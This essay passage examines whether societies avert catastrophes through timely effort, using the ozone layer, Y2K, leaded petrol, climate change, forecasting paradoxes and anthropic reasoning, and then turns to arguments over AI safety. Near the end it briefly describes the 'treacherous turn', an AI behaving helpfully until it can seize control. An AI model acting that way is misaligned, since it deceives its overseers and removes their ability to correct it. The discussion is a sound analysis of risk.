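Some governments did better. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on the day of the Chinese report, and recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. After SARS, it had decided who would take charge and what they would do, much as Grace recommends. Krakovna later commented that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice, at least against dangers like those they have already faced.

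Efforts to prevent the next pandemic improved much less, even though few warnings will be more vivid than COVID-19. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 million and 35 million, and notes how little governments have since spent on measures such as monitoring waste water or cleaning indoor air.

### Visible checkpoints

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that the world would have to change in obvious ways before AI could cause human extinction. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they think a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive unless machines had taken over everything from mining to chip-making. AI could also kill very large numbers of people if someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. The essay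 argues that people would see either change coming and could step in. It adds that they could also intervene as data centres grow, since people have to build them. It concludes that extinction from AI should not be a global priority now, because making it one would draw attention away from harms such as surveillance and manipulation.

The essay responded to a one-sentence statement, published that May, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement, which counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that leaders of the field would keep dismissing the danger until almost the end. But other experts rejected the statement within months, as he would have expected.

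Checkpoints help only if people recognise them as reasons to stop. An economy becomes automated one warehouse and one mine at a time, and no single step has to look dangerous. Ukraine's ground robots suggest how easily people get used to the steps leading to the checkpoint that Richards and colleagues had in mind, though the robots are not weapons of mass destruction and so don't reach it themselves. The essay also assumes that a dangerous system could not get what it needed by manipulating people. It proposes working on the manipulation that AI already makes possible, which is sensible but doesn't show that the same defences would work against a much more capable system.

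The larger gap is that the essay doesn't estimate how long people would have after a checkpoint. Suppose an unmistakable checkpoint leaves five years, and governments need one year to agree and another to put a solution to use. If researchers already know roughly what to do and need two years to finish it, the total is four years and waiting works. If the solution takes ten years of serial work, the total is 12 and waiting fails. If researchers had completed eight of those ten years of work beforehand, the total would again be four.

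A checkpoint could therefore be a good reason to postpone a costly restriction that governments already know how to impose, but it is a poor reason to postpone research on a novel problem, because nobody knows how long that research will take. Richards and colleagues do support research on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation, because it is useful today. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the work needed for an eventual solution is also useful today.

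## Putting a known solution to use

Adopting a solution can take much longer than finding it. Once a method exists, people still have to pay for it, manufacture it and persuade or force others to switch. Programmers repaired most of the world's important computer systems within a few years of taking the year 2000 bug seriously. By contrast, car makers knew of an alternative to leaded petrol in the early 1920s, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars didn't stop until 2021.

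### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Since the ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, losing it would cause more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

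Spray cans were easy to change because other gases worked nearly as well, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and nobody would have paid extra for the substitutes.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade. Nobody had predicted such a sudden loss. Governments had already signed a framework treaty on protecting the ozone layer two months earlier. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the ozone hole had little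 direct influence on the talks, because scientists had not yet explained it.

The producers' incentives probably mattered more. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the original patents had expired. A ban would force customers to buy newer chemicals that only a few large firms could make. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere too, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Historians still argue over how much DuPont was motivated by profit, science and fear of lawsuits.

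So the solution was only partly known when governments adopted the treaty, and the treaty sped up the development of the rest. Electronics manufacturers had considered one CFC almost irreplaceable for cleaning circuit boards, but in January 1988 AT&T announced that a solvent made partly from citrus peel also worked.

Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for the rest. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer members switch. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. It also reports that in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left unspent from earlier years.

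The atmosphere recovers slowly, because CFCs last for decades. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century.

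Gaps in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Chemical companies can still use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the escaping share at about 3.6% and finds that production has been rising. It estimates that these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) lists space debris as another possible cause of delay and says full recovery could slip towards the 2070s.

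Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce HFCs as well, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000 a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate someone's age, or stop. A few systems failed early. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

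Programmers already knew how to fix the Y2K bug. They could rewrite years with four digits, or have the computer read low two-digit years as 2000s and high ones as 1900s. The second method was cheaper but only postponed the trouble, and some programs that used 2020 as the dividing line failed on 1 January 2020. Most of the labour went into finding the dates in millions of lines of old code and testing the repairs, which companies could do by setting the clock forward on a spare machine. Large numbers of people could share this work because little of it had to be done in sequence. The deadline was also fixed and beyond dispute.

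The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion fixing the Y2K bug, and the consultancy Gartner put the worldwide bill at $300–600 billion. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. The American military lost data from some spy satellites for a few hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome tests.

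People still dispute whether all that money was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was not, because people who had done little fared about as well as people who had done a lot. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and neither suffered a major breakdown. Many small American businesses and schools had done nothing. Quiggin thought organisations should have repaired their critical systems in advance and left many of the others until they failed.

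Defenders of the spending reply that Russia relied much less on old, interconnected software. Latecomers could copy repairs that others had paid for, and suppliers such as Microsoft sent corrected software to customers everywhere. These explanations are reasonable for Russia but weaker for Italy, a rich country with plenty of computers. The comparison is good evidence that many minor systems could have waited. It is much weaker evidence about large banks or telephone networks, since almost everyone who ran one had repaired it.

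### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. He already knew that alcohol worked too, and had demonstrated a car running on a blend. But a blend needed far more alcohol than lead, oil companies had no wish to see it displace their petrol, and anyone could make it. General Motors could control the lead additive through patents. (Midgley went on to develop CFCs, as a safe replacement for the poisonous refrigerants of the 1920s.)

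After lead killed refinery workers in 1924, the makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked the government to keep studying the question. The government did not fund those studies, so for about four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

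The first large-scale switch to unleaded petrol began in the 1970s, when American car makers started fitting catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins a converter, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the amount in petrol. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency calculated that removing nearly all the remaining lead from petrol would bring benefits worth more than ten times the cost, or about three times without the uncertain effects on adults' blood pressure. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

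More than 100 countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) helped start a campaign against it. Innospec, one remaining manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Yandell Henderson warned that lead would build up in cities. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

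### Climate change

In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C, a range that later research narrowed but did not overturn. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, when annual greenhouse gas emissions were equivalent to about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By 2025 they were 58.4 billion tonnes, according to UNEP figures in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That was slightly less than in 2024, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that emissions have peaked. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) attributes the dip partly to fewer wildfires and notes that fossil fuel emissions rose a little.

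Technology has meanwhile improved more than almost anyone expected. The price of solar panels fell by more than 99% between 1976 and 2019, and that of lithium-ion batteries by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. Much of the drop came from using the technology. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to meet the demand, and each doubling of the world's solar capacity cut the price of panels by roughly 20%. If every country had waited for cheap panels before buying any, panels would have stayed expensive for longer.

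This has probably helped to lower the forecasts. UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, compared with 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. But to keep the overshoot of the 1.5°C target as small as still possible, emissions would have to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030, and countries' latest pledges add up to only 5–8%. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in the 2026 figures, mainly because UNEP stopped counting the United States' pledge after the country left the Paris Agreement.

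Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* describes a popular argument that technology can make such pledges unnecessary, because every country will want clean energy if it costs less than dirty fuel. Solar power shows that this can work for new electricity supplies. It works less well for replacing coal plants that have decades left to run, for electricity after dark, and for cement, steel and cattle, whose clean alternatives often still cost more. Somebody has to accept a loss in those areas, so diplomats still have to negotiate who bears it. They decide by consensus, which gives reluctant countries a great deal of power. According to inSüdthüringen's *Klimagipfel*, a draft text at the November 2026 climate summit did not mention oil or gas, and Saudi Arabia and India had tried to delay the next major scientific reports.

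### Who pays and who benefits

| Case | Cost of the fix | Who had to act | Who bears the harm | What one defector can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Low compared with the benefits | A few large producers, then every government | Everyone | Delay recovery |
| Year 2000 bug | Hundreds of billions of dollars, once | Each organisation separately | Mainly that organisation and its customers | Little to anyone else |
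| Leaded petrol | Low | Each government and its refiners | People who live near traffic, especially children | Little to other countries |
| Climate change | Trillions of dollars over decades | All large emitters, and eventually nearly everyone | Everyone, especially poor countries and later generations | Cancel others' cuts, if it is large |

Some simple algebra connects these columns. Suppose that action by one country costs it C and brings benefits worth B to the whole world, of which the country itself receives a share f. It gains by acting alone only if

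fB > C

Suppose there are ten identical countries, with B = $100, C = $30 and f = 0.1. A country that acts alone pays $30 and gets back $10, so it has no reason to start. If all ten act, each pays $30, receives $100 and gains $70. But a country that drops out while the other nine continue receives $90 and pays nothing, so each is tempted to leave. If the fix cost $5 instead of $30, every country would gain even by acting alone, so the difficulty would disappear.

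Protecting the ozone layer was inexpensive for the United States relative to the estimated benefits. In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates, which put the benefits of the Montreal Protocol to the country at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion. The United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if nobody else had joined. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one estimate put US benefits at $12 billion and costs at $325 billion. That estimate counted only harm to Americans, and estimates of climate damage have since risen, but the difference helps explain why the US government led on the Montreal Protocol and abandoned Kyoto.

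A defector matters less if others can catch it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Monitoring has had less effect on HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that the treaty also covers. Measurements in the air show more of it than countries report, and in November 2026 members agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and to ask for more analysis. Competing AI companies may be similarly tempted to leave caution to others.

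Leaded petrol does not fit the formula, which implies that it should have been the easiest of the four problems to solve after the computer bug. A country that gave it up kept nearly all the benefit, so f was close to 1, the fix was cheap, and no treaty was necessary. The formula fails because it treats a country as a single decision-maker. The companies selling lead bore almost none of the harm and would have lost their business, while the children who were harmed did not know it and had no say. DuPont could sell the replacement for CFCs, and seed companies could sell heat-tolerant crops, but the lead companies had no comparable product. Whether the firms behind a problem can make money from the solution may therefore matter as much as how many countries have to agree.

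### Three rules for technological fixes

Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* recounts that in 1967 the physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested engineering could often do more about urgent social problems than trying to change society, at least by relieving them while people worked on fuller solutions. In their 2008 *Nature* article "Three rules for technological fixes", Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to identify when this is true. They mainly compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Steven Hill's blog post about the article, also titled *Three rules for technological fixes*, explains that researchers have studied both at length, but their work has improved vaccination far more.

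The first rule is that the technology itself must contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works much the same way whoever gives the injection, whereas how well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the child and the home. The second is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial measures. The third is that research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists, which vaccine developers have but reading teachers have never agreed on.

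Replacing CFCs met the first two rules well. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold without its owner changing any habits, and scientists can measure the chlorine in the stratosphere. The replacement met the third rule less completely, because chemists knew of candidate gases but still had to develop them. Repairing dates in software met all three. A novel problem usually fails the third, because nobody has yet built a core for research to improve.

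Solar panels only partly satisfy the first rule. A panel reliably produces electricity, but it reduces emissions only if someone burns less coal as a result. Sarewitz and Nelson therefore favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. These would act on the cause of warming whatever happened in the rest of the economy, and anyone could count the tonnes removed.

The rules cover which problems a technology can solve, but not whether people will adopt it. Unleaded petrol satisfied the first and third rules from the beginning, but still took most of a century to spread. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing among them and making policy, which is a more modest and realistic use. Carbon removal shows why the later stages matter. UNEP calculates that returning to 1.5°C would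 require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, and doubts whether anyone can do it at that scale. Even if engineers succeed, whoever pays to remove a tonne gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so carbon removal will have few customers unless governments buy it or require others to.

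## What a record of averted disasters can prove

People who trust the urgency thesis usually defend it with a list of disasters that never happened. The ozone layer is recovering, most computers kept working on 1 January 2000, and farmers can still grow enough food. The strength of this evidence depends on how they chose the cases, and most people start with the ones they remember.

### Sleepwalk bias

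Stefan Schubert made a more careful argument from such cases in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into a disaster that they would in fact work hard to avoid. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental collapse or exhausted resources. Schubert thinks most of these catastrophes could have happened if people had not responded with determination and ingenuity.

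One cause he suggests is that extending a trend is easier than predicting how people will react to it, which requires guessing what many governments, firms and inventors will do.

People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. A scientist who says that a city will run out of water by 2040 could mean either, and may not have decided which. If listeners treat a warning as a prediction, it will usually look too pessimistic.

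Speakers may also have a reason to blur the difference between predicting a disaster and warning of what will happen if no one acts. Listeners expect people to respond to a serious danger, so a conditional warning doesn't alarm them much. A flat prediction is more likely to make them act.

Schubert's claim is weaker than Adams's law of slow-moving disasters. He says that sleepwalk bias is one reason to worry less, and that stronger reasons could outweigh it. People who study risks to human survival may already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He also warns against cutting back work on such risks, because an optimistic prediction can defeat itself too.

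Commenters replied with disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The *Titanic* had too few lifeboats, and the crew launched many of them partly empty even though the ship took over two and a half hours to sink. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders took reckless risks because they assumed that the authorities had tamed recessions. Schubert answered that his claim was about averages, and asked whether observers had wrongly expected people to act in these cases or people had just failed to act. Only wrong expectations would be evidence of the opposite bias. This distinction is fair, but Schubert had not counted how often observers erred in either direction.

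Another commenter wanted a representative sample of predictions, and relayed a list of failures that included major fisheries. Canada closed its cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 because so few fish were left, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The list also included the American chestnut, a once common tree that a fungus nearly wiped out in the early twentieth century. Few Americans miss it now, because few ever saw a chestnut forest. Later generations may leave a disaster off the record because they never knew what it destroyed.

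Schubert then added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily tell whether it is coming.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns matter more to voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will pay.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't. The last condition matters most for novel problems, and it has little to do with sleepwalking, because people can recognize a danger, spend heavily and still fail, as they have with an HIV vaccine. Even if forecasters underestimate future effort, it doesn't follow that they underestimate its chance of success.

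### Predictions that change the outcome

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a newsletter essay that builds on Schubert's post, describes forecasts that cannot hit their target because the target moves whenever somebody makes one. A small model shows how this works. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 80% if experts forecast no risk at all, and that every percentage point in their forecast prompts enough work to lower the real chance by 0.6 points. If the forecast is x, the real chance is

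0.8 − 0.6x

Suppose that when experts announce a probability x of disaster, their announcement changes the real probability to 0.8 − 0.6x. The real probability is then 32% if they announce 80%, and 68% if they announce 20%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, where the announced and real probabilities are equal.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that at least one such self-consistent forecast exists whenever the real chance changes smoothly with the forecast. If the chance jumps instead, there may be none. Suppose a government acts only on forecasts above 50%, and acting cuts the chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the real chance 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no forecast is accurate.

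The essay recommends conditional predictions, such as "80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts". These can be accurate however people respond. They would also make the historical record easier to interpret. When somebody predicts a disaster outright and it doesn't come, the prediction alone isn't enough to tell whether the forecast was bad or the response was good.

### How a list of cases misleads

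Lists of people who showed foresight have the same weakness as lists of successful crash programmes. Carl Shulman, who studies risks to human survival, helped to compile examples of people who had predicted something ten or more years ahead and acted on it. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI*, he noted that many of the examples were known because of their foresight or impact. People who prepared for a danger and achieved nothing are much less likely to come to mind, so we cannot use such a list to estimate how often preparation works.

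Successful prevention can also disappear from the record, because nothing happens after either a complete fix or a false alarm. The best way to tell them apart is to look at what happened where nobody acted, as John Quiggin did when he compared countries' preparations for the year 2000 bug. The swine flu alarm of 1976 is easier to judge. It began when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. Only about a fifth of Americans were vaccinated, and the virus did not spread among the rest, so the vaccine could not have been what stopped it.

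People also tend to judge how hard a problem was by how it turned out. Ratings of difficulty made at the time can be badly wrong, as they would have been for an HIV vaccine and for making penicillin chemically. But if people rate difficulty after the outcome is known, solved problems look easy and unsolved ones look hard, so the claim that societies solve hard problems fails by definition. An optimist can make the opposite mistake by counting a routine repair as a hard problem solved, just because the danger was large.

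False alarms are the hardest part of the record to assess, because researchers disagree sharply about how common they are. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

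*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished paper from a project with the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, came to the opposite conclusion. The project collected 71 suggested parallels to the alarm over global warming and kept the 26 that met its criteria. The paper judged none of the 26 alarming forecasts accurate. Governments had acted in 23 of the cases, and the paper rated their actions harmful in 20.

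The rules for classifying cases explain much of the difference. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave high confidence that it did not exist. They therefore left out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government had restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable for a study of regulation, but the claim was still a false alarm.

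The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two of the 26 codings against subjects he knew. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and is thought to cause several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast of harm as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saved lives. One of Gelman's readers would have coded it as accurate. This error alone casts doubt on the finding that none of the 26 forecasts was right.

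Neither project can show how common false alarms are overall, because Hansen and Tickner started with alarms that somebody had already called false, and Green and Armstrong started with alarms that resembled one particular controversy.

### Ten out of ten

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple way to turn a record into a probability. If people have succeeded in s out of n similar cases, the chance of success in the next one is

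(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first case, and that the cases are independent and alike. After ten successes in ten cases, each possible success rate p gets a weight proportional to p¹⁰. The chance that the next case succeeds is the weighted average of p, which is (1/12) ÷ (1/11) = 11/12.

Someone with a list of ten averted disasters could claim a 92% chance of averting the next. But suppose three of the ten were false alarms and the list left out three failures. The corrected list would then have seven successes and three failures. Suppose also that only three of those ten cases were novel problems, and that people solved one of them.

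| Record | Averted | Not averted | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10 | 0 | 11/12, or 92% |
| Without three false alarms | 7 | 0 | 8/9, or 89% |
| With three omitted failures added | 7 | 3 | 8/12, or 67% |
| Novel problems only | 1 | 2 | 2/5, or 40% |

Removing the false alarms hardly matters, because the remaining cases are all still successes. The omitted failures matter far more, and they are harder to find because people compiling a list of successes have no reason to include them. The last row is the relevant one for anyone facing a novel problem, though it rests on only three invented cases.

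Even the original list is less reassuring if more than one danger lies ahead. By the same reasoning, the chance of averting all of the next ten disasters is 11/21, or about 52%.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

A famine or a computer failure leaves people to record it, but extinction does not. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this makes the historical record misleading about the worst natural dangers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The "shadow" is the set of histories that contain no one to observe them.

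Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. In a given period, each has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of those. It also survives on the 500 planets that had none. Observers on the 550 surviving planets look back, and only 50 of the 550, or one in 11, find an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, the ratio is

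(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor by which the historical record understates a disaster's probability grows without limit as the chance of surviving that disaster approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates, based on history, of how likely an event is if it would certainly wipe them out.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this correction is a mistake. He accepts that survivors will tend to find few eruptions in their past. But their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

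We can check the cancellation with the same numbers. Suppose life has survived 11 periods, with an eruption in one of them, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11.

- Life would survive all 11 periods with a probability of about 0.14% if the chance is 1/2, and 39% if it is 1/11. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1.
- Among survivors, the probability of exactly one past eruption is 39% if the chance is 1/2, and 10% if it is 1/11. This favours the higher figure by about 4 to 1, and it is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasised.

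The combined evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a possibly biased coin 11 times and got one head would reach the same odds, even though the tosses had no effect on whether they survived.

Thomas also imagines a Martian named Jill, who studies Earth's history from a planet with no eruptions. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so she can use the observed frequency of eruptions. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for the two to disagree just because Jack could not have lived to see a different history.

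He concedes that one step is open to dispute, since philosophers have not settled how people should reason about chance events that also affect how many observers will ever exist. But the basic point is persuasive, because Ćirković and colleagues corrected for the fact that only survivors can look back at the past, without giving survival its full weight as evidence.

If Thomas is right, humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival are good evidence that natural extinction risks are low. That survival is no evidence about a technology nobody has built yet, because humanity has never been exposed to it. With no past cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, which only reflects the rule's starting assumption.

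### What a fair test would need

A fair test of the urgency thesis would begin with a list of problems drawn up before their outcomes were known. One such list appears in *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Kendall, 1992), an appeal that the physicist Henry Kendall wrote and about 1,700 scientists signed. It named threats to the atmosphere, water, oceans, soil, forests and living species, and gave people "no more than one or a few decades" to avert them.

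In *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017) checked what had happened in the 25 years since the appeal. Of eight problems they took from it, they judged that people had made sufficient progress on only one, the ozone layer. Emissions of the gases that destroy ozone had fallen by 68%. Carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 62% and the number of oxygen-starved "dead zones" in the sea by 75%, while the abundance of wild vertebrates had fallen by 29%. Laplace's rule would turn one success in eight into a 20% chance of success on the next problem, far below 92%.

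That list is also biased, but in the opposite direction. People who write an appeal choose problems that are going badly, and Ripple and colleagues chose their measures afterwards. The eight problems also overlap, since population growth makes several of the others worse. A worsening trend doesn't necessarily mean that the feared catastrophe has arrived. The appeal was too gloomy about population, citing estimates that it would not level off below 12.4 billion and might reach 14 billion, well above the peak that demographers now expect. Schubert could fairly call that an example of sleepwalk bias.

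The warnings on the list would also need dates and definite forecasts, preferably conditional ones. "One or a few decades" could mean 2002 or 2022. Researchers would have to measure how much money and work went into each problem, year by year, to tell whether a problem stayed unsolved despite great effort or because hardly anyone tried. They would also need to compare these problems with similar ones that never became urgent, because some problems improve anyway.

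Somebody would have to rate each problem's difficulty and novelty from documents of the time, without knowing how it ended. The rules for what counts as a solution, a partial solution or a false alarm would also have to be set in advance. At least two people should apply those rules separately, given how badly the radon coding went wrong.

A list of averted disasters would have to be long to show that urgency usually works. On Laplace's assumptions, seven successes in ten cases are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 89%, which includes rates below half. Seventy in a hundred would narrow the range to roughly 60% to 78%.

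AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe, complex problem decades ahead, with little scientific support, few similar problems to learn from and little feedback on whether their work was succeeding. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them on seven criteria, including novelty, feedback and years of notice. None was clearly as good an example as Leo Szilard's early work on the nuclear danger, though six deserved further study. The closest was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria.

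The survey is less one-sided than a list of triumphs because it included some predictions that proved wrong, such as those in the 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. But its candidate cases came from internet searches, friends and a reward for suggestions, and its scores measured foresight rather than whether anyone solved the problem. None of these lists combines cases chosen in advance with a measure of effort and agreed criteria for success, so none can show how often urgency leads societies to solve a problem.

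The survey found that even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually got some. Swiss planners who built mountain defences before the Second World War, for instance, could learn from other countries' battles. AI Impacts thought this could mean either that feedback is so common that people preparing for advanced AI will get it too, or that AI is one of the rare problems without it.

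## Arguments over whether AI's dangers will be fixed as they appear

Some AI researchers expect plenty of feedback. They think AI systems will go wrong in small ways before they can go wrong in large ones, and that developers will learn from the small failures, as aircraft makers did. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI improves gradually, with no sudden leap from harmless systems to uncontrollable ones.
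2. Dangerous tendencies therefore appear first in systems too weak to do irreversible harm.
3. Nobody who builds or governs AI wants a misaligned system.
4. People who see a problem will therefore fix it before it causes a disaster.

The first two premises concern recognition, and the third gives a reason to expect effort to follow. The fourth has to cover discovery, testing and adoption. It does not follow from the third, because people often fail to fix things they badly want fixed, as in the search for an HIV vaccine.

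### Four optimists in 2019

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who thought developers would probably make AI safe without special help from people already worried about it. Together they were the first to state the argument in full.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, put the most weight on gradual progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction, even without further work by longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future. The figure covered only AI systems that work against people in pursuit of their own goals, not war or terrorism. The guess was extremely rough, and Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually high.

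Shah expected a system twice as capable as a person, then one three times as capable, then four, with time to correct each. If AI instead went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%. He trusted that estimate less than his other ones because he found such a world hard to picture.

Together, the two figures limit how likely he could have thought a sudden leap was. If q is the probability of a sudden leap and g is the chance of doom when progress is gradual, then

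0.7q + g(1 − q) = 0.1

Even if gradual progress carried no risk, q could be no higher than 1/7, or about 14%. If it carried a 5% risk, q would be about 8%. Someone who gave a sudden leap a 50% chance but otherwise agreed with Shah would have to put the chance of doom at 35% or more.

Paul Christiano was similarly optimistic, but for different reasons. In Rohin Shah's summary of the interview, Christiano saw two main arguments for doom. The first is that people may be unable to tell a helpful AI system from one that behaves well only until it can seize control, a switch researchers call a treacherous turn. The second is that nobody has a precise definition of "doing the right thing", so developers can't select systems that meet it.

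But Christiano thought any one of several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that averts harm, would be enough. There might be no real problem, a little effort might deal with it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. He estimated that AI risk lowered the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss.

A solution requires all five steps to succeed, whereas a single successful saving throw is enough to rescue the outcome. If three saving throws each had an independent 50% chance of success, all three would fail only one time in eight. But they are probably not independent. If alignment turns out to be very hard, the first two fail together, and the outcome depends on an agreement not to build.

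Christiano also argued that few things could each lower the future's value by 10%, since otherwise there would be no value left. A commenter on Shah's summary doubted this. Arithmetic supports the doubt, because ten independent dangers of that size would still leave about 35% of the value.

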